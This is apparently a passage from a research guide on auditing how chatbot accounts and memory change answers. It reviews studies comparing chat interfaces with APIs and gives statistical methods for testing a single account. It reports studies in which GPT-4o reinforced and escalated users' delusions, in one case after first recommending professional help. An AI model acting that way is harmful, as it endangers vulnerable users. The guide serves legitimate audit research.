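Two other studies suggest that the gap is not limited to Enterprise accounts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with ChatGPT used without logging in, so any difference could not come from an account. Each of 401 questions about bias and safety was sent to GPT-5.3 Instant three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. With web search off, ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, by roughly two to three points. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points and, on one benchmark, left ChatGPT more accurate than the API.

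On the bias benchmark, Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with the same model more accurate in ChatGPT. The two studies used different selections of questions and different kinds of access, so even the direction of a gap may differ from one test to another.

Benchmark scores also don't measure differences in style. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT in Temporary Chat and to the API, three times each.

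| | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Answers with emojis | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers that ask for more information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 52.0% |

ChatGPT asked patients for more information more often than the API did with GPT-5.3, but less often with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's GPT-5.4 responses were longer than the API's because they began with a short introduction. Without it, they averaged 380 words and were shorter than the API's.

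The medical content differed less between the chat interface and the API. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. For GPT-5.3, the lists from two answers by the same route had an average Jaccard index of 0.65, against 0.62 for answers from different routes. The level of care that the answers mentioned, such as an emergency visit, did not differ reliably. A study of whether accounts change a chatbot's tone would therefore be especially likely to mistake a difference between routes for an effect of the account if it used the API as its baseline.

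### Twenty turns instead of one

In a long conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next, so a small difference at the start could grow. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat interface with the API over 20-turn conversations. Kimi K2, a model from another company, played a trusting user with an interest in strange ideas. Its 14 opening messages included conspiracy theories and signs of mania. One was about elevators that seemed to stop on the floor the user had thought of.

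The researchers ran each opening once with GPT-4o and once with GPT-5, in ChatGPT and through the API. The ChatGPT accounts were on the Plus plan and used temporary chats. Two research assistants marked harmful and helpful behaviour in every reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per turn.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
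| All harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface. GPT-5 seemed to behave slightly better through the API, but conversations varied so much that chance could explain the differences.

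From the start, the API version of GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more than the ChatGPT version, which caught up after about turn 15. Some assistants noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT began by recommending professional help and then abruptly changed course, so a one-shot test would have shown the chatbot near its best.

Kirgis and colleagues list several possible causes of the differences between the chat interface and the API, including different system prompts, safety filters and further training. ChatGPT may also pass sensitive conversations to another model, but nothing indicates that the API does this.

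Sending their API calls through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, may also have contributed. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, 2026) stopped using OpenRouter when its results differed from those of the providers' own APIs by up to ten points on a 100-point scale.

Behaviour through the API can also change while the model name stays the same. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API on the same 14 openings. By October, helpful behaviour was far more common than harmful.

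A chatbot's answers on the web can change while its API answers stay the same. Scarso and colleagues asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups. Over about two weeks in autumn 2025, Grok 4's average rating on the web rose from 33 to 71 out of 100, while its API rating stayed at about 25. GPT-4.1 rated the claim 22 points higher through the API in November 2025, while Gemini 3 Pro rated it about 21 points higher on the web in February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave almost the same average rating on both that February, 20.0 through the API and 20.6 on the web.

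### Separating memory from the product

The difference between a user's account and the API has two parts:

(account with memory on − API) = (account with memory on − same account with memory off) + (account with memory off − API).

The total difference between answers from a logged-in chatbot with memory on and answers from the API has two parts. The first is the effect of memory, measured by comparing the chatbot's answers with memory on and off. The second is the difference between the chatbot with memory off and the API, which includes the effects of the product and anything else the account supplies, such as custom instructions. The field study of 800 users measured only the total difference.

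Suppose a user's Claude account runs Haiku 4.5 and, with memory on, sides with both parties in 60% of the quarrels. That is about four points above the 55.8% that Wang and colleagues measured in the chat interface with memory off. It is about 33 points above the API's 27.4%, so using the API as the baseline would make memory's effect on sycophancy look much larger.

Comparing a personalised ChatGPT account with the API can also hide the effect of personalisation. GPT-4o reinforced delusions about half as much in ChatGPT as through the API. If memory had doubled the ChatGPT figure for some user, comparing that user's account with the API would have shown almost no effect.

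Similar problems arise when researchers look for a user's character in a chatbot's answers. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 15 people complete 11 psychological questionnaires and then put the same questionnaires to the chatbots they regularly used, which had memory functions. Across 40 scales, every person's scores correlated with their chatbot's, with coefficients from 0.44 to 0.88. The researchers interpret this as partial alignment with users.

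The correlations could arise without any adaptation if both people and chatbots tend to score high on certain scales and low on others. Testing the same models through the API would not show whether this was the cause, because the API differs from the chat product in more than memory. The researchers could instead compare each person with the chatbots of other participants who used the same model. If people resembled their own chatbot no more than someone else's, the correlations would not be evidence that the chatbots had adapted to their users.

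## How to compare one account with fresh sessions

Chat products differ from their APIs even with personalisation off, so someone who wants to know how their account affects a chatbot's answers should make every comparison inside the product. A careful reader can do this by hand. The test below is for ChatGPT and uses four conditions:

| Condition | Set-up |
|---|---|
| A | The user's own account, with memory and custom instructions on |
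| B | The same account, with both off |
| C | A new, empty account on the same plan |
| D | No login |

The total difference between the first and last conditions is the sum of three smaller ones:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D).

The difference between A and B is the effect of memory and custom instructions. The difference between B and C is the effect of everything else specific to the account, such as its age category, the personality chosen in the settings, location sharing and any hidden trial OpenAI has enrolled it in. The difference between C and D is the effect of logging in, including any restrictions on anonymous visitors.

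A − B is the most useful of these and needs only one account. It is enough for testing whether memory or instructions affect an answer.

Separating memory from custom instructions requires a fifth condition, with the instructions deleted and memory left on. Even that condition may not separate them fully, because OpenAI lists custom instructions among the sources that memory can draw on.

### Why a logged-out answer may come from another model

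Comparing A directly with D takes only a second browser, but for a paying subscriber it probably compares two different models, because the paid plans now use GPT-6.2 Sol and the free plans use GPT-6 Luna. Logged-out users don't get the paid model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says they can't use GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model in the same line, and Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported the same restriction in July.

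The choice of model can change the answers noticeably. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with a factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna therefore gave nearly a fifth more faulty answers than Sol (about 38 for every 32). A tester who compared a Plus account with a free one might have mistaken this difference between models for an effect of memory.

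A subscriber who wants to run all four conditions therefore needs two empty accounts, one on the same plan as the main account to measure B − C, and a free one to measure C − D. Even the free account may not match the logged-out product exactly, because anonymous visitors may face stricter content rules.

The model can also change during a test. In July 2026, ChatGPT moved users who reached their limit for GPT-5.5 Instant to a smaller model that did not appear in the model menu. Free users have since received unlimited text chats, subject to abuse checks, but a tester who sees any message about limits should pause the test. Wang and colleagues, who compared chat interfaces with APIs, sent at most 150 prompts in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they reached a limit.

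### Keeping the test out of the memory

An ordinary logged-in chat enters the account's history, so the first answer can affect the second. This can produce a convincing false result.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain accounting program in half its answers, regardless of who asks. A tester asks for accounting software 20 times in condition A, and the account's memory stores the first recommendation. If every later answer repeats that recommendation, the program will appear in either all 20 answers or none, compared with about ten of 20 fresh sessions. A standard test (explained below) gives a *p*-value of about 0.0004 in either case, even though the account held nothing relevant when the test began.

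ChatGPT's temporary chats largely solve this problem. A personalised temporary chat gives condition A, and an unpersonalised one gives condition B. According to OpenAI, neither kind creates or updates memories. The choice between them also controls plugins, which connect ChatGPT to apps such as Gmail, so the difference between A and B includes any effect of plugins.

A few mistakes can still spoil the test:

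- Temporary chats are unpersonalised by default. A tester who forgets to change this will collect a B answer and file it under A.
- Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which memory can then use. This applies even if the chat began without personalisation, so the tester should copy the text elsewhere instead.
- Switching memory off and on in the main settings is a bad way to alternate between A and B, because it can delete the memory under test.
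- Logging in after a logged-out trial can bring that trial into the account. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains that the latest logged-out conversation appears in the sidebar once the user creates an account. Condition D therefore needs its own browser profile, in which the tester never logs in.

The user's other chats can also change memory during the test, so it's best to finish in one sitting and not use the account for anything else until the test is done. Comparing copies of the memory summary from before and after will reveal some changes, but not all, because the summary is incomplete.

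A personalised temporary chat may not behave exactly like an ordinary chat. The tester can check this by running a few ordinary chats at the end of the test, when adding them to the account's history can no longer affect the other results.

Claude's incognito chats and Gemini's temporary chats don't use memory, so condition A needs ordinary chats in both products. The tester has to delete each chat before starting the next, along with any new memory topics in Claude. Comparing the first ten A answers with the last ten may show whether the account drifted during the test.

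### Running the trials

1. Write down the exact prompt, the feature to count and the number of answers to collect. "Names the company anywhere in the answer" is a clear rule, while "sounds more positive" needs examples before two people could apply it in the same way. Decide now how to count refusals and answers that only ask for more information.

2. Record what the account contains, including its plan, memory summary, custom instructions, personality and age category. Many people have never looked. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang and colleagues report that 68% of active ChatGPT users didn't know that its stored memories existed.

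3. Use the same model, reasoning setting, language and network throughout. Turn off device location sharing, or B and C may differ in location. Also turn off Fast answers, which ignore memory, in the personalisation settings. Logged-out visitors can get them too and may not be able to turn them off.

4. Decide whether to allow web search, and apply the same rule in every condition. If search is on, memory can change the search terms as well as the answer. This is a real effect of the account, but changing search results add noise.

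5. Start a new chat for every answer, and send nothing but the prompt. For condition C, use unpersonalised temporary chats, as in B. Otherwise the empty account will gradually fill up, and the two conditions will differ in the type of chat as well as the account.

6. Work in rounds. Each round contains one answer from every condition, in an order drawn at random. If OpenAI updates the model halfway through, the update then affects all conditions about equally. Rounds also spread out any effect of the time of day, which ChatGPT has taken more into account since August 2026. On a phone, users can stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them, which makes this quicker.

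7. Save everything before closing the chat: the full text, the time, the model shown and any sources listed below the answer. A screenshot helps because ChatGPT can now include charts and interactive elements. It can also start to answer while it's still searching, so wait until it has finished. A logged-out chat disappears as soon as the user starts another.

8. Give each answer a random number, remove the list of memory sources and pass the answers to someone who doesn't know which condition each came from. An answer that begins "Since you run a bakery" gives the condition away, so remove such phrases if the coder is judging tone. They matter less if the coder is only looking for a company's name.

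A tester working alone can use a text search to count names in the answers. A chatbot can also label the answers if it runs in a session with no access to the account, but a person should check a sample. In Wang and colleagues' study of chat interfaces, people reviewed 1,280 items that software and GPT-4o mini had processed, and agreed with 98.7% of the results. Most of those items had a definite right answer, so a chatbot judging friendliness may do worse.

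Twenty rounds of four conditions produce 80 answers. At two minutes each, that takes a little under three hours.

### Counting one company

In an invented example, Priya runs a bakery and has used ChatGPT for two years. She asks, "What accounting software should a small business use? Name five products." The test counts how many answers name Acorn, a fictional company. Acorn appears in 18 of 20 answers from the empty account and 7 of 20 from Priya's account with memory on.

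Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. It is a permutation test, but it uses a formula instead of actual shuffling. Acorn appears in 25 of the 40 answers. If the condition makes no difference, any 20 of the 40 could have been the fresh ones, and the probability that exactly *k* of those 20 name Acorn is

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(20, 25 − *k*) / C(40, 25),

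where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For 18, this gives 0.00037. Adding the more extreme results, 19 and 20, brings the total to 0.00039. A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so the *p*-value is twice that, or about 0.0008. Chance is a poor explanation.

The other conditions help to find the cause. If 17 of the 20 answers in condition B name Acorn, B hardly differs from the empty account, while the difference between A and B has a *p*-value of about 0.003, so the cause is probably the memory, custom instructions or plugins in Priya's account. If only 8 of the 20 name Acorn, the cause is probably something else. It might be her choice of personality, or OpenAI might have assigned her account to a different version of the model.

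A second empty account on the same plan would help in that case, because two accounts may differ for reasons unrelated to their owners.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose instead that Acorn appears in 15 of 20 answers from Priya's account and 18 of 20 from the empty one. The *p*-value is about 0.41, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large. But this is only weak evidence that the account makes no difference. If the true rates were 75% and 90%, a test with 20 answers per condition would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

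The number of answers needed per condition, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, is roughly

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average. If the fresh rate is 90%, the results are:

| Rate in the user's account | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% | 32 |
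| 75% | 100 |
| 80% | 200 |
| 85% | 690 |

Fisher's test is slightly stricter than the formula assumes, so it needs more answers, about 113 for the second row. Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. With 20 answers per condition, the test can reliably detect a change only if the account's rate falls from 90% to a little under 50%, so an afternoon's work can detect only large effects.

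The tester should choose the sample size in advance and keep to it. Checking the result at five evenly spaced points and stopping as soon as it becomes significant raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

### Which prompts are worth testing

Open requests for recommendations are usually the most sensitive to personalisation, because many answers are reasonable and a user's tastes can affect the choice. But some open questions get almost the same answer each time, as the one about cuisines did in the 2025 field study. A few trial runs in a fresh session will show whether a prompt has this problem.

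Answers from fresh sessions also help the tester choose what to count. Suppose something in an account triples the odds that an answer names a product. If the product normally appears in 50% of answers, its share rises to 75%, and the tester needs about 58 answers per condition to detect the change. If it normally appears in 2%, its share rises to just under 6%, and the tester needs about 410 answers per condition. A product that appears in roughly half of fresh answers is therefore a good choice.

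The tester shouldn't reuse the trial runs as data for the main test. If the trial answers mention thirty products, one will probably show a large gap between the account and the fresh sessions by chance. Choosing that product and then testing it on the same answers would make the gap look more significant than it is.

Questions about settled facts are poor tests of personalisation. A user's history is unlikely to change a chatbot's answer about the boiling point of water, and repeated answers to such questions agree closely anyway. In Wang and colleagues' tests of seven chat systems, pairs of answers to the same question from ARC, a benchmark of school science, were both right or both wrong at least 97.6% of the time. For AA-Omniscience, a much harder test of expert knowledge, the figure ranged from 81% to 94%.

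A settled fact is still useful as a check. If the account and the fresh sessions disagree about it, something is probably wrong with the set-up, such as the use of two different models. The explanation in a factual answer can also be personalised. An answer about compound interest might use a bakery loan as its example, but the tester would notice this only by counting examples as well as correct results.

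In the survey in *Personalization Double Binds*, users wanted personalisation for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones, and more often for travel and employment than for technology and law. These figures describe what users want, so they don't predict which prompts will produce personalised answers.

### Comparing whole lists

Priya asked for five products, and counting only Acorn ignores the other four. To compare whole lists, the tester can use a simple distance, one minus the Jaccard index. Two lists of five that share four items contain six different items in total, so their distance is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. If they share three, the distance is 0.57. Before calculating this, the tester has to decide which names count as the same product, for example whether the basic and premium versions are one item or two.

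The next step is to average the distances in three groups of pairs: two fresh answers, two answers from Priya's account, and one of each. Suppose these averages are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.61. The first two show the noise floor. The test statistic is the excess over it:

*T* = 0.61 − (0.40 + 0.44)/2 = 0.19.

A permutation test then shows whether 0.19 is more than chance would produce. A spreadsheet or short program can do 10,000 shuffles. If the answers came in rounds, it should swap labels only within a round, so that a change in the model halfway through can't affect the result. The *p*-value is

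(number of shuffles with *T* at least as large + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If 12 of the 10,000 shuffles reach 0.19, the *p*-value is 13/10,001, or about 0.0013.

Very small tests can't produce a low *p*-value, however different the lists are. With three answers per condition and free shuffling, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels doesn't change *T*, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four answers per condition, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.03.

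This distance ignores the order of each list. If the top position matters, the tester can count how often Acorn comes first in each group and compare the counts with Fisher's test. A large *T* doesn't show how the lists differ. Priya's lists might favour other products, or they might vary more than the fresh ones. Counting how often each product appears may suggest an explanation afterwards, which the tester can check with a new set of answers.

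### Testing many prompts

If an account has no effect and the tester tests ten independent prompts at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each feature counts as a separate test, so checking three features on each of ten prompts makes 30 tests.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result needs a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

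The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which both groups of researchers named Wang used, is less strict. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as significant. Here is an invented set of ten, of which the table shows the first six:

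| Position | *p*-value | Threshold | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.030 | No |

If the other four p-values are all larger than 0.05, four prompts count as significant, compared with five without any correction and two with Bonferroni's. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, so it suits a search for prompts that deserve a closer look. Bonferroni's correction is better for someone who plans to make a public accusation based on a single prompt.

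When most effects are real and large, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure removes few significant results. Of the 63 comparisons between chat interfaces and APIs, 43 had *p*-values below 0.05 before correction, and 42 remained significant after it. Bonferroni's correction would have left 26 significant.

### When no difference appears

A non-significant result means that the test did not detect a difference, and a confidence interval shows how large a difference the test could have missed. With 18 fresh answers and 15 from Priya's account naming Acorn, the 95% interval runs from 38 points lower in her account to 9 points higher, so a large effect and no effect are both plausible. If the counts were 90 and 88 out of 100, the interval would run from 11 points lower to 7 points higher, which would rule out a large effect on this feature but not a small one.

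Even a precise result applies only to that prompt, feature, model and state of memory. The account may have had no relevant memories, or ChatGPT may not have used the ones it had. Planting a distinctive fact in the account can help show which. The result may also change after the user has had more conversations or OpenAI has updated the model.

Even a significant result can give only a rough estimate of the gap. For 18 against 7, the observed gap is 55 percentage points, but the interval runs from 25 to 73. Reporting both counts and the interval is more informative than reporting only the *p*-value.

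### One account is one user

Running the prompt 100 times in Priya's account gives a good estimate of the answers she gets from ChatGPT. It gives almost no information about the answers other people get, because all 100 runs depend on the same memories and settings. Another user's memories might make Acorn a more likely answer.

Suppose ChatGPT names Acorn to the average user 60% of the time, and individual users' rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of an estimate for all users is then

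√(0.04/*m* + 0.20/(*mn*)),

where *m* is the number of randomly chosen users and *n* is the number of answers from each. The first term comes from differences between users and the second from variation between answers. More answers from the same person reduce only the second. Here are three ways to collect 100 answers:

| Users | Answers from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 points |
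| 25 | 4 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Asking 100 people once gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't show how much of the variation comes from their accounts. The field study of 800 users had this problem. Asking 25 people four times each is almost as precise, and it can separate differences between accounts from differences between repeated answers on the same account. Measuring the effect of memory and instructions as well would take eight answers per person, four under A and four under B.

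The formula also requires a random sample of users. Accounts borrowed from 25 friends or colleagues will probably belong to people with similar jobs and interests, so the memories stored in those accounts may push the answers in the same direction.

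## What can be learned from a single answer

Sometimes there is only one answer to study. Suppose a user posts a screenshot of something ChatGPT wrote last month. The account's memory has changed since then and OpenAI may have replaced the model, so nobody can ask the question again under the same conditions. The screenshot may still be evidence that the account affected the answer, but how strong that evidence is depends mostly on what the answer contains.

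### How far one detail shifts the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(detail | memory shaped the answer) / P(detail | memory did not).

Suppose a detail appears in 2% of fresh answers and would appear in 40% of answers shaped by memory. Seeing it once multiplies the odds that memory shaped the answer by 20, so odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) become 5 to 1 (83%). If the detail is missing, the original odds fall only to about 1 to 6.5, because most answers shaped by memory would lack it too.

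Anyone can estimate the 2% by running the same prompt in fresh sessions, as long as the same model is still available. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, paying users could keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Showing that a detail is rare takes many answers. If it appears in none of 50 fresh answers, its true rate could still be as high as 6%, and seeing it once would then multiply the odds by about 7 instead of 20.

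The 40% is a guess, because nobody can rerun the account as it was. With a lower figure, such as 10%, the odds in the example would rise only to 5 to 4.

These invented figures show why some details are much better evidence than others:

| What the answer contains | Fresh answers | Answers shaped by memory | Odds, starting from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the user's small home town | 0.1% | 20% | 50 to 1 |
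| A little-known book the user once praised | 2% | 40% | 5 to 1 |
| A warm, chatty opening | 50% | 65% | About 1 to 3 |

An unusual personal detail is strong evidence because a chatbot would rarely produce it by chance. A warm tone is weak evidence, since it is common in fresh answers and has many other possible causes, such as a personality setting or a new model. The default model that arrived in May 2026 used fewer gratuitous emojis for everyone, so a user who compared screenshots from April and June could have seen a change unrelated to their account.

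The calculation compares memory with chance, but a personal detail can also come from elsewhere in the context. For example, the "Half Moon Bay" sign behind Willison's dog would have been weaker evidence of memory if his account data had named the town. If the user is well known, the model may have learned the detail in training and be able to connect it with them from the account name alone.

The fresh answers must also come from the same product. In the 2025 field study, the API never recommended Grindr, but ChatGPT recommended it to dozens of people who weren't queer men. A queer man who saw it in ChatGPT and compared that answer only with the API's might have wrongly concluded that the chatbot knew his orientation. Wang and colleagues also report that ChatGPT recommended BLK, a dating app for Black singles, to 6 of 189 Black participants. We would need to know how often it recommended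 BLK to everyone else to tell whether race mattered.

People also tend to share surprising answers. If a thousand people with no relevant memories ask the same question, about 20 will see a detail that has a 2% chance of appearing, and they are the ones most likely to post a screenshot. Picking out the detail after reading the answer causes a similar problem. If an answer could contain any of 30 independent details, each of which appears in 2% of fresh answers, there is a 45% chance that at least one will appear even if memory has no effect.

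### Planting a fact

A user who still has the account can test whether its memory reaches new chats by saving a harmless, rare preference. For example, they could tell ChatGPT to remember that quinces are their favourite fruit, then ask how bicycle gears work in one new chat and ask for a dessert to make on Saturday in another. Neither question mentions fruit or memory. The user should also ask both questions in sessions without access to that memory, to check that quinces rarely come up anyway.

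| Quinces in the dessert answer? | Quinces in the bicycle answer? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The fact reached the new chat, and ChatGPT used it where it was relevant |
| Yes | Yes | The fact also affects answers where it doesn't belong |
| No | No | ChatGPT may not have stored the fact, loaded it or chosen to use it |
| No | Yes | Memory is still likely, because quinces have no place in an answer about bicycles |

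An answer that matches the preference being tested is much more informative than one that doesn't. Suppose ChatGPT follows a stored preference 71.3% of the time, as in OpenAI's own tests of the 2026 system, and suggests quinces in 1% of dessert answers when no preference for them is in memory. One dessert with quinces then multiplies the odds that the preference was in memory by about 70, while one without them divides the odds by only about 3.5. Failures on three different food questions would divide the odds by about 40 if they were independent, but they might all have the same cause.

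Memory could have affected the bicycle answer even if quinces don't appear in it. ChatGPT could have used other memories, or the preference could have changed the answer without being mentioned.

Telling ChatGPT to remember something is an unusually strong cue. To test what it picks up without being told, the user can mention quinces in passing and allow time for the background process to run. Either way, planting a fact changes the account, so the user should run any other comparisons first. The test can show that memory can affect new answers, but not that it shaped an earlier one.

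### One answer to each of twenty prompts

A participant in a field study may have answered many prompts only once each. Each answer may prove little on its own, but a rank test can combine them.

The tester first chooses a score, such as the number of compliments an answer pays the user, and decides whether to count the highest or lowest scores. For each of 20 prompts, the tester then collects 19 fresh answers from the same product and plan, and ranks the logged-in answer among them. If the account makes no difference, the logged-in answer has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. The probability that it comes first for exactly *k* prompts is

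P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ.

On average, chance produces one first place in 20 prompts. The probability of four or more is about 0.016, and the probability of five or more is about 0.003. The tester has to choose in advance whether to count first or last places, because the probability of getting five or more of either is about twice as high.

Ties are common when the score is a simple count, and the tester should break them at random. If the logged-in answer and four fresh ones tie for the highest score, the logged-in answer has a one in five chance of being ranked first.

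The test needs 380 fresh answers but only 20 from the account. If the account's answer would come first for 30% of prompts, the test has an 89% chance of finding at least four such prompts. At 20%, the chance falls to 59%.

A significant result applies to the account across all the prompts, so it doesn't show which answers memory affected. Memory may not even be the cause. If the test scores answers by length, for example, the logged-in answers may be longer because the user once chose a more talkative personality. As in the repeated comparisons, the logged-in answers should come from personalised temporary chats where possible.

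This is a simplified version of the rank-based uniformity test that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced for a different problem. Some companies sell API access to models that anyone can download, and a customer may want to know whether the company is running the advertised model or a cheaper, compressed version.

The original test takes one API answer per prompt and compares it with many answers from a local copy of the advertised model. It scores an answer by finding each token's rank in the local model's list of predictions and averaging the logarithms of those ranks. Zhu and colleagues chose this score because it separated models better than the four others they tried.

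Each API answer's rank becomes a number between 0 and 1. If the two models are the same, these numbers should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²,

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest rank. With the same number of API calls, this method detected substituted models more reliably than two other statistical tests.

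The simplified version uses fresh sessions instead of a local copy, and a feature that a person can count instead of a score based on the model's predictions, because the public can't download the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also uses only one end of the ranking. If the logged-in answer came between third and sixth for all 20 prompts, the simplified version would miss the pattern because there would be no first places. The original test would detect it, since chance would almost never produce such a pattern. A tester can also apply the Cramér–von Mises formula to the simplified ranks in a spreadsheet, but should decide to do so before seeing them.

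### Asking the chatbot what it knows

It would be easier to ask the chatbot what it knows about the user. In the field study of 800 users, Wang and colleagues tested this with a question whose answer was easy to check: "What is my name?" These are the results for ChatGPT:

| | Gave a name | Said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 251 users who had supplied their name | 154 (61%), 9 of them wrong | 97 (39%) |
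| 149 users who had not | 36 (24%), 15 of them wrong | 113 (76%) |

ChatGPT denied knowing the name about twice as often when the user hadn't supplied one (76% against 39%). By Bayes' rule, a denial only about doubles the odds that the user hadn't supplied a name. An answer that gives a name is only slightly stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds that the user had supplied one by about 2.5.

"Supplied" here means supplied in custom instructions, so ChatGPT may have taken the 21 correct names in the second row from saved memories or the account itself rather than guessing them. The 15 wrong names are harder to explain. One participant reported that ChatGPT's saved memories about them were all false, including their name, age and job. Someone else may have used that account, or ChatGPT may have stored false information. The study used GPT-4o mini, and newer models may answer more accurately.

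A chatbot's explanation of its own answer has a similar weakness. When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned Half Moon Bay before. This was probably right, but the town was in the model's context when it replied, so it could have given the same explanation even if something else had caused the sign.

The list of sources under a ChatGPT answer is more useful, because it can show a particular chat or saved memory that the user can open. But an empty list doesn't rule out memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* reports that only some of the chats the model searches appear in the list.

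The user may not know what the account contains either. In the field study, 68% of ChatGPT participants did not know about the memory bank (the list of saved memories). Among those who had something stored there, the figure was 55%. In addition, 67% of Gemini participants did not know that it used their search history. If someone posts a screenshot and sincerely says that ChatGPT has nothing stored about them, their statement is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is stored.

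After looking at their memory banks, 23% of ChatGPT participants wanted to remove something for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. At that point, 91% planned to use memory in future, but by the end of the survey only 26% chose to keep personalisation on. Wang and colleagues attribute this fall to seeing personalisation at work. The survey's design may also explain part of it. The researchers had asked everyone to turn memory on for the study and offered instructions at the end for turning it off, so some people may have been restoring their old setting.

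### The memory page, the export and the access request

Users can also look for records of what the company holds. There are three main routes, and each leaves something out:

| Route | What the user gets | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory page | A summary or list of what ChatGPT remembers now | Less relevant details, some sources and, usually, earlier versions |
| Data export | Chats with their dates and models, plus other account data | Deleted chats and a separate record of memory |
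| Legal access request | By law, a copy of the personal data the company holds | Training data the company can't link to the person, and anything it overlooks |

The memory page is the quickest to check, but it shows the account's current state, which may have changed since ChatGPT wrote the answer. On some plans, OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories, which may help to reconstruct an earlier state.

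According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive and can't restore deleted chats. People can't export data from the settings while logged out, or from Business and Enterprise accounts. For a disputed answer, the most useful part of the export may be the record of which model produced it. The files that Dash and colleagues analysed included this record.

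Those researchers had to find saved memories by tracing the "bio" tool's messages through the conversations. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a community list of export files from February 2026, lists no separate memory file either. Tracing may miss memories written by the newer background process, which works outside the chats. OpenAI also warns that uploading the conversations to another account does not transfer memories or custom instructions, so users can't rebuild an old account from its export.

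A legal access request should reveal more. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond, and the European Data Protection Board considers that it must provide the data itself, not just a summary, according to the law firm Timelex. A user could ask specifically for the memory state, the inferred age category and any other inferences about them.

In practice, a request can take much longer. *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a request that someone in the Netherlands sent to OpenAI in June 2023. The person complained about the response. OpenAI confirmed that it had provided a copy of the data in October 2024, 16 months after the request and three weeks after the Commission wrote to the company.

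The person had also asked for any personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that it has no index linking its training data to individuals. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found this person's. But such a search would miss other mentions of them. Verdict reports a similar complaint, in which a public figure received data from their ChatGPT account but not what the model had learned about them. An access request therefore can't rule out training as the source of a personal detail.

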